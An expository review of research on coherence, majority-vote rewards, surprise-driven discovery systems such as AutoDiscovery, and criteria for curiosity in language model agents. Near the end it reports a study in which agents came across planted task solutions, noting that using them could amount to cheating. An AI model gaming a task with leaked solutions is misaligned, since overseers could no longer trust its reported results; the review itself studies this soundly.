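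This need not conflict with Potash's finding that longer reasoning did not go with greater coherence. Filbry and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning, while all of Potash's models reasoned to some extent. Some reasoning seems to help a great deal, but more does not necessarily help further.

Reasoning can also entrench a belief. An ideal reasoner cannot predict which way their own credence will move, as the conservation of expected evidence implies. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's starting belief predicts the change:

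change in belief = M × starting belief + a constant.

If M is 0, a model's starting belief does not predict how that belief will change. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 will rise by 0.05 more, or fall by 0.05 less, than one that starts at 0.3. He and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason step by step about forecasts, disputed opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly each model held its view.

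M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.04 per step for forecasts and 0.10 for disputed opinions. Random mistakes in reading the starting beliefs would tend to lower M, so they do not explain the positive values. When a model debated a copy of itself about forecasts, M was never significantly different from 0.

For forecasts, values of M further from 0 were associated with worse Brier scores. Training models to bring M closer to 0, as He and colleagues suggest, could reward a model for never updating its beliefs, because such a model would have an M of exactly 0. M can therefore reveal one kind of bad reasoning, but it would be a poor training target by itself.

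*DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type when new evidence went against a model's earlier belief. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B. The models tested are now fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, turned coherence into a method for training models without human labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with claims that nobody has marked as true or false, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. It looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another:

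score = α × [sum, over all claims, of log P(label | claim and all the other labelled claims)] − number of contradictions.

The number α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Each term in the sum is the negative of a label's surprisal for a model given the other labels, so labels that predict one another have low surprisal. This resembles C. I. Lewis's idea that each member of a coherent set is more probable given the rest.

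Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims. The first pair is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the reverse. The second is a similar pair about writing correct code and cheating on the tests that check it. The table adds invented probabilities to these claims.

| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label given the others | Total surprisal | Contradictions |
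|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | 0.6 bits | 0 |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.70 | 2.1 bits | 0 |
| Honesty and cheating are more harmless | 0.30 | 6.9 bits | 0 |
| All four claims | 0.95 | 0.3 bits | 2 |

The last row shows why the score needs a penalty for contradictions. Labeling every claim "true" makes each label easy to predict but doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. The second row is more troubling, because systematically reversed labels are also consistent with one another. They score worse only because the model already associates harmlessness with honesty.

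Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to an earlier one, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting claims and picks the one with the best score.
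4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the fall gets larger and the search goes on.

The researchers then trained the model on the labels or included them as examples in its instructions. The table shows the percentage of new cases that Llama models judged correctly.

| Task | With correct labels | With ordinary human labels | With ICM labels |
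|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1 | – | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | – | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | – | 79.7 |

People judged the blog posts with only about 60% accuracy. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about the same on average as an assistant trained on high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

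ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, a concept the model had no reason to think of. Without the check for contradictions, ICM almost always gave every claim the same label on the task about helpful replies.

### How much of the success is due to coherence

ICM's results look less impressive beside simpler methods. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Much of the benefit came from showing the model what the task was. Feeding the model's predictions back to it as examples and removing contradictions closed 83–100% of the gap, without directly searching for labels that predict one another.

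They also found a leak in the test about misconceptions. ICM judged consistency using information about which answers had the same correct label, so one obvious answer could reveal several others. When they ran the original code on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. With larger training sets of up to about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels improved results by about 10 percentage points, while the simple methods mostly failed to improve or got worse.

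Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation of why such methods can work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, with each answer conditional on those before it. The most coherent set is therefore the one with the lowest total surprisal. They prove that, among methods of a certain kind, the best guarantee of accuracy comes from measuring coherence with the prior that best approximates the process that produced the correct answers. A model whose prior is badly wrong has no such guarantee, but they argue that the best available prior is usually a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. On this account, the model improves by using coherence to apply what it learned earlier to new questions.

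Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for cases where another pattern might be more prominent than truth. They tested a simpler method that they had found to be about as accurate as ICM, along with other methods, but not ICM itself. When a maths prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, almost all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political side better than the facts. Sorting statements by political side is coherent, so the labels could support one another without tracking the truth.

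### Rewarding the majority answer

A more common reward for consistency uses majority voting. The model answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. Suppose the correct answer to a maths question is 15. If a model says 12 seven times, 15 five times and something else four times, training will make it more likely to say 12. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes training as a race between the leading answers, and the outcome depends partly on which answers the model happens to produce.

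*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that as Qwen2.5-7B trained on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, its answers increasingly agreed with one another without a matching gain in accuracy. *TRUER* (2026) reports an audit of another small model in which rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of all reward errors late in training. The reward's overall accuracy still looked high because wrong answers outside the majority correctly earned nothing.

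Yet training a model on its own majority votes often works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which it raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only made the model more confident in the majority answers it already gave, it could not have corrected so many wrong ones.

Their explanation is that a model learns from many questions at once. They calculated that a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions. Across five models, the average direction of training was the same with majority labels as with correct ones, within the margin of error.

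The kind of error mattered more than the number of errors. Reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards at random did not change the direction of training, but reversing the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, did. As with independent witnesses, errors tend to cancel out when they have separate causes and add up when they are shared. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect majority voting to fail when a misconception is widespread, or when a model returns to the same questions until errors accumulate. Such repetition may explain why majority voting did badly on a small set of competition problems. Even in their own experiment, training on correct answers ended up ahead.

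A model's prior knowledge also matters, which is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' theory. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models with extensive earlier training in mathematics and science could learn from rewards based on their own outputs. Llama models generally could not, but one succeeded after further training on mathematics and on worked examples of reasoning.

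Asking the same question in different words can make shared errors less likely. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority voting eventually caused a sharp fall in accuracy, while a method that used both original and rephrased questions remained stable. Rephrasing can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but it would not expose a misconception that the model holds under every wording.

### Novelty in the model's own words

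Some researchers reward language models for novelty instead, to stop them from settling on one way of answering too early. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, discuss a method that gives a bonus for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text:

perplexity = 2 to the power of (average surprisal per token, in bits).

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* rewards consistent lines of reasoning and adds a bonus based on perplexity. If a model gives each token in its answer a probability of 1/4, for example, the average surprisal is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. The bonus works against the reward for consistency because it favours answers to which the model assigned low probability.

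Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling any of this curiosity. In their view, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, acts where it expects those predictions to improve, and keeps what it learns. A perplexity bonus rewards a model only for how unusual its own text is. They accept that varied answers can be useful, such as when a model is stuck, but an unusual answer gives the model no new information about the world. A bonus for perplexity alone could also favour gibberish, much as an agent rewarded for prediction error can end up watching a television that shows random noise.

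The objection applies equally to rewards for consistency, because a model that compares its own answers does not check them against the world either. Such rewards can still be useful, since the text a model learned from contains a great deal of information about the world, and agreement among the model's answers can help recover it. But if the text repeats a common mistake, the model's answers may all repeat it too. More answers from the same model probably would not reveal the mistake, though a calculation or an experiment could.

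## AI systems that search for surprising discoveries

A language model that can write and run code can check its guesses against data as well as against one another, but it also needs a way to choose which guesses are worth checking. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that makes this choice itself. Researchers give it a dataset but no question, and it looks for hypotheses whose test results reverse a language model's judgment of whether they are true.

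### How AutoDiscovery works

The system repeats these steps:

1. The language model proposes an experiment on the data and a hypothesis about the result.
2. The system shows the model the hypothesis alone and asks many times whether it is true. The answers can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. The model writes code for the experiment, and the system runs it.
4. The system shows the model the results and asks the same question again, just as many times.
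5. The system turns the answers into a belief before and a belief after the experiment. It records a surprise if the belief has crossed 0.5.

The formulas for the two beliefs are

belief before = (1 + "true" answers before) / (2 + answers before)

belief after = (1 + "true" answers before and after) / (2 + answers before and after).

Suppose the system asks ten times in each round. If the model answers "true" 8 times before the experiment, the belief is 9/12, or 0.75. If it answers "true" only once afterwards, the belief falls to 10/22, or 0.45, which counts as a surprise. (Agarwal and colleagues call this a "surprisal", but it measures a change in belief, not how improbable the result was.)

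The table compares this case with two others. The calculation of Bayesian surprise uses Agarwal and colleagues' approach of treating each belief as a beta distribution, a curve that narrows as the number of answers grows.

| "True" answers before and after | Belief before | Belief after | Bayesian surprise | Counts as a surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, then 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 3.5 bits | Yes |
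| 6, then 3 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.7 bits | Yes |
| 10, then 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 6.8 bits | No |

The largest change does not count, because the model was so confident at first that even nine "false" answers out of ten leave the pooled belief above 0.5. The original system therefore rewarded small changes near the threshold and ignored some large ones. In February 2026 Agarwal and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in belief. They also let the model answer on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because yes-or-no answers exaggerated moderate beliefs.

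Pooling the two sets of answers is a compromise between two opinions, not conditionalization. Agarwal and colleagues defend pooling with an example. GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan started at 0.96. After the model read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers alone gave 0.51, as if it had no earlier view. Pooling gave 0.74, which seems better than 0.51, but if the facts really cancelled out, conditionalization would have left the belief at 0.96.

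To choose where to look next, the system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, with each new one growing out of earlier findings. It follows the branch with the highest priority:

priority = share of the branch's tests that were surprising + C × √[2 × ln (tests in the parent branch) / tests in the branch].

The number C sets how much the system favours neglected branches. Suppose C is 1 and a parent branch has had 12 tests, split between two smaller branches. The first had ten tests, three of them surprising, and the second had two, neither surprising. Their priorities are 1.00 and 1.58, so the system tries the second branch next. If the second branch also reached ten tests without a surprise, the system would go back to the first.

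### What the surprises were worth

Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and finance, testing 500 hypotheses on each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods, and found the most on 17 of the 21 datasets. With a newer model, o4-mini, a simpler search that always followed the most successful branch did equally well. Because all the methods used the same reward, the comparison measures how well the system finds surprises but doesn't test whether those surprises are worth finding.

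A second study, by Agarwal and colleagues, compared Bayesian surprise with three rewards based on asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people rated each of more than 500 hypotheses, and scored interest and usefulness from 0 to 1.

| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interest | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
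| The model calls it surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| The model calls it interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The model calls it useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The very large difference in surprise suggests that a language model's expectations are a fair guide to those of educated people, and that asking a model whether something is surprising is a poor substitute for testing it. Agarwal and colleagues describe the raters as domain experts, but raters needed only a master's degree or doctorate in a broad area such as engineering or natural science. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. They also reported whether they believed the hypothesis, not whether the result surprised them, so "surprising" here seems to mean contrary to what they believed.

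Ratings of interest and usefulness hardly differed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these qualities are too subjective to guide a search. A simpler explanation is that searching for surprise did not lead to more interesting or useful questions. The ratings do not show whether it led to more valuable answers, because raters judged how useful it would be to know whether a hypothesis was true. Someone confident in a false belief will see little point in checking it, even though they may gain the most from doing so.

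Some of these surprises will be false, as some surprising findings in psychology have been. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that tests 2,000 false hypotheses overnight. At the usual 5% error rate, about 100 will seem true, and a search that rewards surprise tends to favor such flukes. Members of the AutoDiscovery team checked 175 experiments and judged about 98% of them to be sound and correctly coded, but a sound experiment can still produce a false result by chance.

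Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *StatefulDiscovery*, score how well the evidence supports a claim separately from how much the claim adds to understanding. A statement that dyslexic readers read more slowly may be well supported but add little, while a bold explanation of why they do may add more but have weak support. When a result departs from what their system predicted, the system can make the surprise a new topic to investigate if the current investigation is otherwise settled. If the investigation is still open, the system treats the surprise as a reason for caution. Using surprise as a signal in this way is easier to defend than treating it as a measure of success. On 40 datasets, language models acting as judges preferred the system's claims to those of the closest rival 31 times.

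### A test on breast cancer

Cancer researchers have tried AutoDiscovery on a much-studied dataset of 1,097 breast cancer patients. In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues report that a first run tested 100 hypotheses. The results made 27 of them more credible, but the researchers judged none clinically useful. An oncologist then spent about four hours writing short comments on these hypotheses, and the system used the comments in a second run of 500.

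One of the largest increases in belief in the second run was for the hypothesis that two genes that restrain immune attack are more active in lobular breast tumours than in ductal ones, the more common type. Doctors had thought lobular tumours provoked little immune response, and several immunotherapy trials had excluded patients with them.

Majumder and colleagues then checked the result in a separate group of patients. The difference was in the same direction but small, with median activity of 5.54 against 5.48 for one gene and 5.51 against 5.45 for the other. They also found more of the relevant immune cells in 12 lobular tumours than in healthy breast tissue. This finding supports the idea that these tumours attract immune cells, but it doesn't test the comparison with ductal tumours.

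The case shows that the system can find a lead worth following. It is weaker evidence that the oncologist's comments made the difference, since the second run was also five times as long. The finding was also not entirely new. Earlier studies, including some of the same data, had already pointed to stronger immune responses in lobular cancer, so a result that surprises a language model may already be published. Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* describes an economist who was studying how academics edit text written by AI. The system pointed her to an effect of education that she had not been looking for, and she later confirmed it independently.

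### Surprise at what the system has already found

AutoDiscovery could count the same discovery as surprising twice, because each time it tested a hypothesis, it asked the model for a belief without mentioning any earlier results. For example, if it unexpectedly found that fish evolve faster in smaller rivers, it might then propose that fish evolve more slowly in larger rivers and record a second surprise.

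Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens. They call the original measure static surprise. For evidence-informed surprise, the system shows the model the results of the 25 most similar hypotheses it has already tested, then asks for its belief. In both cases, a surprise is a change of at least 0.3 in the average belief.

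In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, the number of surprises fell 37%, from about 85 per run to 53. Agarwal and colleagues call the missing surprises spurious. The 37% is a net figure, because about 54% of the original surprises disappeared while new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared. Agarwal and colleagues count the new ones against the method, as cases where earlier findings misled the model. But some may be real discoveries, because a person who has seen a pattern hold many times has more reason to be surprised by an exception than someone who knows nothing about it.

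They also asked experts in neuroscience and social science to look at hypotheses alongside the five most similar earlier findings. The experts thought the earlier findings were informative about 13 of the 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of the 32 in social science (25%). Both shares are lower than the model's, but the samples are small and the experts saw fewer findings.

The obvious remedy is to reward evidence-informed surprise instead. Agarwal and colleagues tried this, and the system found almost exactly as many evidence-informed surprises as before. A likely reason is that the reward affected only which branch the system continued. Within a branch, it still picked the next hypothesis at random from a list of candidates. They therefore changed how it picks:

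- It skips a candidate if earlier findings shift the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, since those findings have probably given away the answer.
- It prefers candidates that least resemble the hypotheses it has already tested.
- It removes candidates that restate earlier hypotheses or one another.

With all three changes, runs of 500 hypotheses produced 31% more evidence-informed surprises, or about 41 more per run. Roughly half of the gain came from removing duplicates.

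Surprise can measure discovery only if the beliefs it is measured against account for earlier findings. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, where the posterior from one observation becomes the prior for the next. The same reasoning suggests that the beliefs should also account for published research, as Agarwal and colleagues had proposed in their first paper.

A system that searches only for lasting surprise gains little by repeating its own experiments. Once it has recorded a fluke as a finding, it treats a repetition as a duplicate, and the filter skips related hypotheses because their answers seem obvious. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting. Since surprising results are often false, it would be worth reserving part of the system's budget for replication, even though replication would probably produce few surprises.

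### Sampling and investigating

Amayuelas and colleagues doubt that most such systems investigate anything. They think current language model agents explore "stochastically", by drawing varied outputs from an unchanging model. An agent studying a new material this way could generate many hypotheses, test them in any order and add the failures to its notes. A curious agent would instead keep several competing hypotheses, work out what each predicts, and run the experiment that best separates them. It would then revise the hypotheses and use them to choose the next experiment.

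They set out five conditions for curiosity and suggest behavioural tests for the first four.

| What the agent must do | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Predict how its environment will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| Improve those predictions during the task by observing | See whether its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that has not made the observations |
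| Choose actions partly for what it expects to learn | Offer two equally useful actions, and see whether it prefers the more informative one only while it has a reward for learning |
| Keep the improvement after the observations have left its context, the text it can use at one time | Clear the context and see whether the improvement survives, then clear its stored records and see whether it disappears |
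| Choose for itself what to investigate | – |

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious about a subject someone has given it. The fifth applies only to open-ended curiosity. Most current systems fail at least one condition. For example, an agent that stores notes on its failures may do better next time, but it does not choose actions based on what it would learn from them. Systems that search for better programs or proofs can be very successful, but people decide what counts as better.

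Amayuelas and colleagues answer three objections. One is that a model already learns from the text in its context, perhaps in a roughly Bayesian way. They accept that this could meet the first two conditions, but reply that the model does not choose its actions in order to learn and loses what it has learned when the text is gone.

Another objection is that agents with tools already interact with the world. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that observing is not the same as learning. They cite *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), in which the experimenters left complete solutions where agents would come across them. In one set of computer tasks, the agents saw the solution in about 80% of runs but opened or used it in 37% to 50%. In another, over 90% of runs showed the agents a description of a command that would display the solution, but the agents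 used the command in less than 7%.

A model might ignore a file labelled as the solution because using it looks like cheating, so ignoring it may not be purely a failure of curiosity. But Engländer and colleagues also found that the instructions that made agents use the solutions most often gave the best results on the original tasks, which came without solutions. They tested only a few models, and stronger ones may behave differently.

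The third objection is that reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that this training usually happens before the agent is deployed, so it cannot help the agent respond to what it has just seen.

Amayuelas and colleagues' conditions are useful, but the complaint that the model stays the same is weaker than it sounds. Someone who always conditionalizes still learns, even though their prior fixes in advance how they will respond to any evidence. Amayuelas and colleagues in effect allow for this, since WorldLLM, one of their examples of a system that meets the first four conditions, never changes its language model. Instead, it revises a written list of hypotheses as it observes. The criterion should be whether the whole system, including its records, learns and acts on what it has learned.

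AutoDiscovery does fairly well by this standard. Amayuelas and colleagues think it comes closest to meeting the fifth condition, because it chooses its own questions, although only about datasets that people supply. They note that the original version kept its results in the search tree without updating a model. The evidence-informed version goes further by using stored findings to adjust its predictions about later hypotheses.

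AutoDiscovery, however, rewards surprise after an experiment and does not calculate beforehand how much an experiment is likely to reveal. Yuh, Park and Choi (2026) make that calculation in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*. A language model proposes types of equation that might describe an unknown system. A separate program then fits them to the data, works out how probable each one is, and picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain. On four benchmarks, this method predicted results more accurately than agents that relied on a language model's judgement alone.

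Choosing experiments by expected information gain avoids rewarding flukes. But a system that is confidently wrong, like the person who was certain that a coin was fair, predicts little gain from the experiment that would correct it. Rewarding surprise afterwards can help, because it directs the search towards subjects on which the system's beliefs have proved unreliable. A system could use expected information gain to choose most experiments and investigate large surprises further.
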